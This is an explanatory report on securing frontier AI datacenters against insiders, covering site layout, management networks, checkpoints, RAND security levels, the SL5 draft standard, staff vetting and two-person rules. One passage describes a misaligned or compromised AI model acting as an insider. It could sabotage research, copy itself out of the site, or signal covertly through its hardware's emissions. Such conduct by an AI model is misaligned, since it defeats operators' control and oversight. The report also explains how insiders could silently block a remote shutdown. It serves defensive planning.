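# Securing frontier AI datacenters against insiders: site access, tamper-evident hardware and remote shutdown

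## What an AI datacenter contains and what an insider could do there

A frontier AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of computers on which a company trains and runs its most capable AI models. Most of the computing happens on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the large amounts of arithmetic AI requires. Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it.

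Hundreds of employees, contractors, vendors' technicians and guards have legitimate access to an AI datacenter or its systems. Fences and firewalls do little against these insiders, because their jobs let them past both. Protection has to come from vetting them, preventing anyone from working alone on the sensitive parts, and using hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it. Some designers also want a way to shut the machines down remotely.

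Official guidance tends to cover either the computers or the building around them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the computing side and leaves the perimeter, the power and cooling plant and the staff to a separate effort. *Data Centre Security* (2022), guidance for owners from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and National Cyber Security Centre, covers those areas. Its advice on doors and contractors is good, but it is written for datacenters in general and doesn't discuss AI training.

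### From the fence to the racks

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, is a useful example because much of its layout is public. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which the research group compiled from satellite images, filings and company statements, lists eight buildings with about 103 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment each. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of them. Epoch puts the last two in service around 1 November, for a total of 824 MW and an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the builder, as cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The whole campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts because cooling and lighting also use power.

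The site's outer boundary has a fence and a gate, and the site's cables run through underground chambers nearby. In *Data Centre Security*, CPNI says the covers of these chambers are often overlooked and advises owners to lock and monitor them. The fence keeps out fewer people during construction. Crusoe, the company that built the campus, still had six buildings to finish when the first two went live in September 2025, and the trade outlet Converge Digest reported an expected peak of 5,000 construction workers.

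The plant inside the fence includes substations, chillers and, next to Building 2, a gas-fired power station. A building management system, which has its own controllers and network, usually runs the cooling and ventilation. Someone who can log in to it may be able to stop the computers without going near them. CPNI therefore advises owners to operate the system from a secure area, not from reception, and to check whether it connects to clients' networks. CPNI also suggests placing building equipment outside the data halls, so that technicians who service it have no reason to enter the halls.

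At many sites, telecom companies connect their lines to the local network in a "meet-me room", which their engineers and contractors need to enter. Beyond it are the data halls. A state filing for Building 2 at Abilene lists four of them, plus an office. The halls contain racks, cabinets that hold the servers and their accelerators. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack. A second high-speed network connects the racks, so that many thousands of chips can work on one model. Separate storage systems hold the training data and the saved models.

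While a model runs, its weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer packages together with the accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sites that must withstand the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around this memory because the data in it is unencrypted during computation. Even if the disks are encrypted, then, the weights are readable somewhere in the building whenever a model is running.

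### The management network

Most servers of this kind also contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. It sits on the motherboard, works independently of the server's operating system and connects to a separate management network. An administrator can use it remotely to read temperatures and power draw, change how the server starts, install firmware (built-in software that runs beneath the operating system) and switch the server off and on. A site with 50,000 GPUs is too large to manage by hand, so it needs something like this. The machines that schedule jobs, manage accounts and monitor the system belong to the same management zone.

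A misused password does more damage in the management layer than anywhere else on the site. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls this layer a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in the management controllers, including leaked credentials, remote takeover through insecure interfaces, and a path from the controller into the server it manages.

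An operator would most naturally send a remote shutdown order over this network, so whoever controls it can issue such an order or interfere with one. An administrator with enough rights in the management zone may also be able to edit the logs that record what administrators do. Several of the signs described later are of little use unless a copy of those logs goes somewhere that person cannot write to.

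### Who owns what, and who works there

Four companies share the Abilene site. Robb (2025) reports in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI supply the computing equipment. According to the datacenter directory Baxtel, Crusoe leases the buildings to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. The last column of the table is based on CPNI's description of a typical site, not on a staff list from Abilene. CPNI describes a small operator staff that shares the building with clients' engineers, guards, cleaners and maintenance contractors.

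| Part of the site | Who owns or runs it at Abilene | Who would normally work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power infrastructure | Lancium, the land and power developer | Electrical engineers, utility contractors |
| Buildings and cooling | Crusoe, the landlord, with two investment partners | Facility technicians, guards, cleaners |
| Racks, accelerators, storage | Oracle, the cloud company, which owns the chips | Oracle's engineers, technicians from equipment vendors |
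| Management network | Probably Oracle, since it runs the capacity | Administrators, many of them off site |
| Models and checkpoints | OpenAI, the AI developer | OpenAI's engineers, mostly off site |

OpenAI's weights thus sit on Oracle's chips in Crusoe's building. OpenAI can vet its own engineers, but it is connected to the person who repairs the chillers only through a chain of contracts. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" at shared sites, in which the users, the model's owner and the datacenter's operator each need protection from the others. The Foundation for American Innovation analyzed only datacenters with a single owner and a single tenant, unlike Abilene, and warned that other arrangements make the problem harder. The arrangement also varies by site. According to Epoch AI, SoftBank will own the hardware at two of the seven US Stargate sites and Oracle at the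 other five, and several developers are putting up the buildings. A security plan that names the party responsible for each door and password therefore has to be rewritten for each site.

### Why checkpoints are hard to protect

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's state, saved to storage at intervals during training. Sites need checkpoints to recover from hardware failures. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. After a failure, the operator replaces or bypasses the faulty machine and resumes from the latest checkpoint, so the run loses only the work done since that copy. If checkpoints are saved hourly, a failure sets the run back by half an hour on average, plus the time to restart.

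The same file is a complete copy of the model that other machines can load. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A full training checkpoint is several times larger because it also records the state of the training algorithm, but a thief who only wants to run the model does not need that part. An operator cannot solve this by keeping fewer copies, because each one removed makes the next breakdown more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and finds that the usual security standards do not cover it adequately.

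### Four things an insider could do

**Copying the weights** requires an account that can read the checkpoint store, administrator rights on a server that has the model loaded, or physical access to the drives. The insider then has to get the copy out, either over the network or by carrying it off the site. Possible signs are a log entry for a file the person had no task with, an unusually large transfer, or a missing drive. A digital theft leaves the original in place, so no missing file reveals it. It is easier to detect at the site boundary than inside the cluster, where a copy from one store to another can look like a routine checkpoint. Most traffic in the cluster runs between the site's own machines, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the volume.

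**Sabotaging a training run** takes either write access to the training data, the code or the checkpoint from which the run will resume, or physical access to pull cables. Hardware breaks every day, so a few extra failures are hard to notice. A subtler saboteur changes what the model learns. This can also look accidental, because defective chips sometimes return wrong results without any error message, a fault that Guo and Tomlinson list as a threat in its own right. The signs to look for are a checkpoint whose cryptographic fingerprint differs from the one recorded when the system saved it, an unexplained jump in the training measurements, and faults that coincide with one person's shifts.

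Sabotaging the plant requires only a key to a pump room or a login to the building management system, and the landlord's staff may hold both. Temperatures climb and alarms sound within minutes, but intent is hard to establish, particularly when someone failed to act. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts deliberately ignoring maintenance procedures as sabotage. CPNI advises investigating every unplanned outage and giving customers enough detail to notice a pattern.

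**Altering hardware so that it leaks later** requires some time alone with an open server, or a management password. A vendor's technician has an opportunity when replacing a failed board. The alteration can be physical, such as an added radio transmitter, or a change to the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious firmware can sit in a memory chip on the motherboard and survive both a reinstalled operating system and a new disk. Signs of tampering might include a broken seal, firmware that no longer matches the vendor's version, or a repair that does not match its work order. But the leak may happen months after the alteration, and the technician may have changed jobs by then.

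**Triggering and blocking a shutdown** seem to require the same kind of access, but triggering one is much easier to detect. Anyone with the right management password or physical access to the right breaker can trigger a shutdown. Everyone notices, and investigators can use the logs or door records to trace it to an account or a badge. An insider could block a shutdown by disconnecting a hall from the management network, or by loading firmware that acknowledges the power-off command and then ignores it. On-site generation adds another route. Abilene has gas turbines as well as a grid connection, so its computers might keep running after the grid supply is cut. This kind of tampering can go unnoticed in ordinary operation because nobody is sending the shutdown command. One reason to hold shutdown drills is that a failed drill would often be the first sign of tampering.

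### Malicious, coerced, careless and impersonated insiders

CPNI defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. CISA's definition is wider and includes everyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. The wider definition is more useful to someone designing a site, because nobody can know in advance which staff intend to misuse their access.

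The malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance. CISA mentions people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal, and insiders recruited by an outside group. A coerced insider may wish the company no harm. The pressure can come from blackmail, threats to relatives or the law. *Data Centre Security* points to China's National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence agencies compel Chinese organisations and individuals to work on their behalf. A background check at hiring can easily miss coercion, because the pressure may start years later.

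Careless insiders are probably the most common kind, and they can cause outages as serious as a saboteur's. CISA separates negligence, where someone knows a rule but ignores it, such as by holding a secure door open for the person behind, from accidents. In October 2021 one misconfigured piece of network equipment took Meta's services offline for more than six hours, and engineers had to travel to the datacenters to fix it. Carelessness also makes the last kind of insider threat easier, in which someone impersonates an insider and uses their access, through a forged identity card, a borrowed badge or a stolen password. The logs then record the impersonator's actions under an innocent employee's name. Contradictory records can reveal the impersonation, such as when a badge opens a data hall while its owner is logged in from home.

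An AI model might also act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the site, either because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developer did not intend, or because an attacker has compromised it. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a "distinct form of insider threat", and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard includes no measures specific to misaligned models. According to the draft, defences against states are expected to cover much of the same ground, and later revisions will probably address the threat more directly. Some of its general provisions are still relevant. Experiments that models run themselves must stay outside the Weight Enclaves, the isolated part of the network with direct access to protected weights. The draft's explanation of why racks there need radio shielding also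 mentions that an advanced model could perhaps communicate covertly by modulating the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware.

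## Choosing which attackers to plan for and which standard to build to

How much a site should spend on guards, vetting and shielding depends on who might attack it. A locked cage may stop a thief who wants to resell GPUs, but it is little use against a foreign intelligence service that has spent two years befriending the technician with the key.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so choosing a level means deciding which attackers to plan for.

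### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from government and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only two specialised in insider threats, so the advice on staff is probably less well supported than the advice on software.

With the experts' help, RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. OC3 includes crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

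RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights (attack vectors). It included a method if it found evidence of successful real-world use. Without such evidence, it included the method if several experts said undisclosed cases existed, or if most experts thought it was new but likely to work. Five of the 38 work through people, using means such as bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. Another seven involve physical access and range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

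For each vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops, and RAND published a rough centre of their opinions, not a calculated average. The scores mostly assume that the target is an average tech company with SL1 protection, so a high score for bribery would be a poor guide to the odds at a site that already vets its technicians and never leaves them alone.

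RAND placed most countermeasures at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore them. RAND also used judgement to adjust placements, for example to add backup layers in case one defence fails.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and attackers' recruitment of staff, which are the main concerns at a site with hundreds of legitimate visitors.

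### What RAND asks of buildings and staff

SL2 requires guards and a visitor log, but its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is therefore the lowest level worth considering for an operator concerned about insiders. The table shows the main physical and personnel measures that RAND adds at each level from SL3 up.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Added physical measures | Added personnel measures |
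|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for hidden devices; break-in tests | Insider threat programme; security training; a way to report risks; staff know that the company monitors access to weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | More guards and electronic surveillance; a detailed log of all access; no personal devices near the weights | Advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors and others with influence |
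| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Many more guards; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections; hardware with most communication disabled | Protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where protection should match what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence.

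RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same category as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. This can mislead a site owner, because an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against. RAND's categories are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can have an insider as well as a state's hacking tools. SL3 should be enough against a technician who acts alone or sells to criminals, but the site needs SL4 or SL5 if the technician sells to an intelligence agency.

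The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company cannot secure the weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights, but only through restricted software that makes copying difficult.

### Sabotage and outages fall outside RAND's scale

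RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, though it acknowledged that the integrity and availability of models matter too. Of the insider acts described earlier, the scale deals directly with copying the weights and with altering hardware to steal them. It does not deal with ruining a training run, wrecking the cooling or blocking a shutdown, so a site could meet every benchmark and still have no plan for an insider who does these things.

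Some measures against theft may even make outages longer. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. Its example is a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault.

A follow-up RAND study extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge that helps a company train better models. It lists 44 attack vectors and five corresponding levels. The study covers more kinds of secrets, but its concern is still unauthorised access, not sabotage.

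### The SL5 draft standard

RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top level into requirements that a company can build to, and Thiergart and colleagues published the SL5 draft standard in March 2026. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and datacenter providers.

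The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using a state's infrastructure and access accumulated over decades. The draft explains why anyone would spend that much on a single company with the example of a developer close to fully automating AI research. That developer's model could be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the revenue from selling access to it.

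The draft is broader than RAND's scale. Besides weights, it covers research, software, and model inputs and outputs, and it aims to preserve integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Its building requirements come from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly classified information. Which parts apply depends on whether the site must resist only theft or also sabotage, so the owner has to decide this before the architect can use the draft.

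Version 0.1 concentrates on constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing the organisation, because these take years. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A company can hire guards in that time but cannot easily rebuild a data hall, and chip makers need years to add new security features. A company planning to open a site in 2028 may therefore have to make many of these choices in 2026.

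Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay lists only what to add or change, so a company that already follows the catalogue can quickly see what is new. But a site could satisfy version 0.1 in full and still fall well short of SL5, because SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later revisions will include the detailed mapping to those controls.

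### Other standards a builder can use

Many datacenters already hold ordinary security certifications. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls. Both are useful, but the company decides which parts of its business the audit covers, so a customer should check whether it covers the data halls and the management network or only the head office.

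In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis comparing ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST frameworks with the needs of AI training. It found that the frameworks work well in the settings they were designed for, but were not written for AI training. For instance, they lack shared terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint poisoning, so two companies may record the same attack differently. They also rarely call for adequate protection against leaking radio signals, except at classified sites. The foundation suggests starting from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs different controls. The Task Force took a similar approach with its overlay.

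The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a security specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and calls for logs that nobody can alter or delete. Unlike RAND's scale, it also addresses recovery, including how to resume training after a failure or an attack. A builder needs another source for physical security, such as walls and guards.

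The same is true of NIST's draft SP 800-239, the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson described earlier. The draft is meant to support later security guidelines and offers only basic recommendations itself. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and, as Guo and Tomlinson's publication page shows, invited comments until 25 September.

More standards are on the way. NIST (2026) held a workshop that July whose agenda lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL3 standard could matter more to most builders than the SL5 draft, because SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders and is much cheaper to reach. For now, a builder can combine RAND's SL3 list with NIST's control catalogue for the computers and the UK guidance described earlier for the building.

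### What US procurement law requires

NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a repost of an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that it could end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The alert also finds that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by datacenter operators, tenants and model owners, but that its security measures put more weight on the operator's duties. At a site like Abilene, that would mean more work for Oracle than for OpenAI.

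Congress has already gone further for military suppliers. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, signed into law on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists insider threats, tampering and theft among the risks to cover. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. They will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so they could cover a datacenter landlord as well as the developer.

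The section sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. It also requires the Secretary to weigh the cost of slowing down AI development, which gives contractors an argument for lighter rules. The duties depend on a sale to the department, so they would probably not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research, which is the case that most concerns the SL5 Task Force.

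### Who decides that a site has passed

Under ICD 705, a government official decides whether a room is fit for classified information. The SL5 draft gives that role to the company's chief security officer or the site security manager. This is practical, since no public body currently accredits private AI sites, and an outside inspector with the full plans is one more person who could leak them.

But the person deciding whether a campus may open works for the company that loses money every week it stands idle, and the campus costs tens of billions of dollars. A site security manager might also be judging their own work. RAND's SL4 list addresses part of this problem by requiring a security team that can refuse compromises other parts of the company want. At a shared site, it also matters whose security chief signs, because OpenAI's may have no authority over Crusoe's doors or Oracle's administrators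 unless the contracts provide it.

Outsiders can already check some of a site's security. RAND's SL3 benchmark refers to the top level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a US programme for assessing defence contractors. Its SL4 benchmark requires compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest rules for cloud services that federal agencies use. Neither programme was designed for a site full of accelerators, but both involve assessors independent of the company's management. From SL3 upwards, RAND also wants an elite external team to attack the site, with access to its design, and to include insider threats in the tests. If the owner shares the results, customers have evidence beyond the security chief's signature.

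### What level developers have reached

Nobody appears to have reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible", and Thiergart and colleagues still treat it as a goal for the end of the decade. Hardware is one obstacle. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control this itself. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. So as of March 2026, a site that relied on these chips could not meet the draft's hardware requirements, however well it controlled physical access.

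RAND's public evidence on the lower levels is vague. Its study of algorithmic insights says these levels resemble industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", which is a guess about the industry rather than a finding about any company. The 2024 study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

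A developer's claim to be at SL3 is therefore its own opinion until someone else has tested it. The claim may also hold for only part of the business. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's computers. A company might protect a training cluster well while its researchers use a copy of the same weights under looser rules. Anyone assessing the claim should ask which settings it covers and whether the testers tried to recruit or impersonate an employee.

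### Whether a private site can resist a determined state

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. They have a strong case. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. US intelligence agencies alone carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A state can also reuse the tools and access it already has, so attacking one more target costs it relatively little. And it may be able to apply legal pressure or threaten families, which no company can match.

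Other experts disagreed and considered RAND's SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker. That seems optimistic, given that RAND says state hackers often stay undetected for years. A more convincing reply is that even the most capable states run few top-priority operations. A site at SL4 should stop most of the much more frequent OC4 operations, so the attacker would have to use one of its few top-priority operations on this site instead of another target. Even a site at SL5 might not stop every top-priority operation, since RAND's definition requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

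The size of the weights also helps the defender. A spy can memorise a password or a design idea, but not several terabytes of weights, so a site has a chance of noticing or blocking the transfer. Their size does not help against sabotage, because a malicious change to a training run may need only a few lines of code.

Government help is the other common answer. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both expect that private companies will probably need it, and the Task Force lists as an open question whether vetting by a private employer can ever be good enough. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Government help could give companies access to intelligence and background checks they cannot get on their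 own, but it would not guarantee success, as the breaches at the intelligence agencies show. RAND also assumes that the hostile state is foreign, and warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

An owner can start building before settling this argument. RAND generally recommends putting one level properly in place before paying for the next, but if time is short, it advises starting early on the measures that take years. For a new campus, this could mean opening at SL3 with walls, cable routes and chip contracts that leave SL5 possible later. The owner would pay for some features that may never be needed, but adding them to a working data hall would probably cost much more and take the computers out of service.

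## Vetting staff and requiring two people for sensitive work

Vetting and monitoring lower the chance that someone with access is hostile, and two-person rules limit what a hostile person can do alone. A site needs both, because even good vetting misses some hostile people and a careless colleague can defeat a two-person rule.

### From the job description to the last day

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask a company to start vetting by giving every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. (These are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rate the protection of a whole site.) SenL-1 is for positions with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, the people who handle the weights themselves. The company reviews the levels once a year and whenever a job changes significantly.

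Job titles are a poor guide to the right vetting level. A junior administrator with rights across the management network can do more harm than a senior researcher who only sends prompts to the model. A cooling contractor may be able to shut down a data hall despite having no access to the weights, so a company that considers only theft could rank him too low. At a shared site like Abilene, the contracts also have to specify who ranks and vets the landlord's guards and technicians.

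| Level | Vetting | What the access agreement adds | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form | Non-disclosure terms, acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same terms as SenL-1 | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel, acknowledgement of dual authorisation | Between 13 and 18 months |
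| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and with references | Rules specific to custodians, restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on Standard Form 86, the questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The government's version covers past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and criminal records. A company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully access. Someone who starts work before the checks are complete needs extra safeguards, most obviously an escort.

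Employees sign the access agreement before they receive any access, and again at least once a year. Although it won't stop a spy, the signed agreement lets the company act on a hidden second job or an unreported trip without having to prove theft.

Passing the checks shouldn't give someone access to everything at that level. The safest default is to grant access for one task and have it expire automatically. For example, a badge might open one hall until the end of a work order. Otherwise people collect permissions as they change teams, and after a few years nobody remembers why a network engineer can read the checkpoint store.

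Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest to close monitoring of everything custodians do on the isolated systems at the highest. If the company finds a warning sign, it can suspend the person's access immediately and rescreen them early. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive post.

The draft's personnel section adds nothing to the general control for departures in NIST's underlying catalogue, which leaves the site to set its own deadline for removing access. That deadline should be minutes after departure for an administrator or custodian. Someone has to cancel the person's badge, disable their accounts, collect their login tokens and change any password they shared with colleagues. If they held part of a split key, the company should replace the key.

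### Two people in the room

The draft requires two-person integrity in its Red Zones, the hardened areas where protected information may be processed or stored, so two authorised people must be present at all times. SenL-5 holders may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site logs what they do.

The escort has to understand the work, because a guard who watches a technician replace a board will notice a camera but probably not the wrong firmware. The two people also have to stay within sight of each other, which is easy to forget in a hall with long rows of racks.

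This rule requires a lot of staff. Forty custodians working 40 hours a week put nine or ten people on duty at any hour, before holidays and sickness, which is enough for four pairs. Abilene has eight buildings, and hardware fails in them every day. If a visiting technician doesn't count as one of the two authorised people, each repair occupies a pair. The owner can appoint more custodians, but some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. It might be better to separate the roles, so that some people are cleared to supervise the halls but have no account that can access the weights. The draft gives both privileges to the same level.

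### Two approvals for one command

Dual authorisation applies the two-person rule to software. Under the draft, each company lists the commands that need it, with emphasis on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys. If an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian.

In an approval workflow, one person submits a command, such as an order to copy a checkpoint to another store, and the server holds it until a second person logs in with their own hardware token, reads the request and approves it. Before running the command, the server confirms that two different authorised accounts took part and that the text is exactly what the second person saw. Without the check on the text, the requester could change the destination after getting approval. An administrator who can add accounts or switch off the two-person rule can bypass it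 alone, so those changes also need two approvals.

The alternative is to split a cryptographic key. Software generates a random number as long as the key and gives it to one custodian. It then combines the number with the key, bit by bit, and gives the result to a second custodian. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the key, so an administrator cannot simply skip the second person. But the computer that joins the pieces briefly holds the complete key, and someone who controls that computer can copy the key.

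### How two-person rules fail

Someone who receives sixty approval requests a day, all of them legitimate so far, will soon approve the next one without reading it. To reduce this risk, a company can require approval for fewer commands and show the approver in plain language what each command will change. It can also send an occasional fake request to see whether anyone rejects it.

A two-person rule fails when staff share credentials. If a custodian leaves a token in a desk drawer, or tells a colleague the PIN to save a trip to the office, one person can give both approvals and the log will still show two names. Fingerprint readers and cameras help, but a company also has to make it easy to find a second approver late at night, when people start lending tokens.

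Two-person rules need exceptions for emergencies. NIST, whose text the draft builds on, tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when public safety requires an immediate response. Many companies therefore keep an override account that one person can use, but an insider could exploit it. The override should allow only protective actions, such as closing a valve or cutting power to a burning rack. It should not let one person export the weights, because no emergency requires that. Each use should set off an alarm elsewhere and be reviewed the next day.

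Then there is collusion, where both people are in on it.

### The arithmetic of forty custodians

Suppose a site has 40 custodians and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The 1% is assumed for illustration, not measured. The chance that all 40 are honest is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 33%. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹, or about 27%, which leaves about 6% for two or more.

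If one person could copy the weights alone, the site would have a 1 in 3 chance of employing someone willing to do it. Under a two-person rule, the chance of employing at least two willing people is about 1 in 16, and they would still have to work together. The chance that both members of any particular pair are willing is 1 in 10,000.

These figures depend on custodians being compromised independently of one another, which is a poor assumption when a state is recruiting. An intelligence service that has won over one custodian can ask that person which colleagues are in debt, which are resentful and which work the same nights. It can also use the same threat on several people with relatives in the same country.

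A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of running a recruitment campaign against the site, and each custodian has a 20% chance of giving in if it does. Without a campaign, nobody is corrupt, so each custodian's overall risk is still 1%.

| | Independent custodians | One state recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for each custodian | 1% | 1% |
| At least one corrupt | 33% | 5% |
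| At least two corrupt | 6% | 5% |
| A given pair both corrupt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

In the second column, a site with one corrupt custodian almost certainly has another. The two-person rule still makes it harder to bring two of them together, but it barely changes the chance that the site employs enough corrupt custodians for a theft.

NIST suggests rotating the people who share dual authorisation to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation limits how long two corrupt people work together, but it also makes them more likely to be paired at some point. Suppose 40 people share these duties and exactly two are corrupt. If the site divides everyone into 20 fixed pairs, the chance that the two are partners is 1 in 39, but if they are, they have as much time together as they like. If the site instead reshuffles the pairs at random for every shift and all 40 work each time, the chance that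 the two have been paired at least once after 39 shifts is about 64%.

Rotating partners makes it more likely that two corrupt people will eventually share a shift, but they can't choose the date, and a theft that takes several sessions is much harder to finish. An honest partner may also see the traces the next day. Rotation also gives a recruited custodian less time to win over a partner. To get these benefits, the site has to draw the pairs at random, announce them late and forbid swaps. Pairing people from different teams or employers makes it less likely that the same recruiter has reached both.

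### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on the platform that runs Google's AI datacenters. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts in August but found that the evidence supported the rest. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

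Much of the detail comes from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecution's allegations. Google had many of the controls described above, including guards, cameras, badge readers and two-factor logins, and it limited sensitive files to staff whose jobs involved them. One system logged transfers out of the network, and another raised an alert if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door somewhere else. Ding's contract barred him from competing work.

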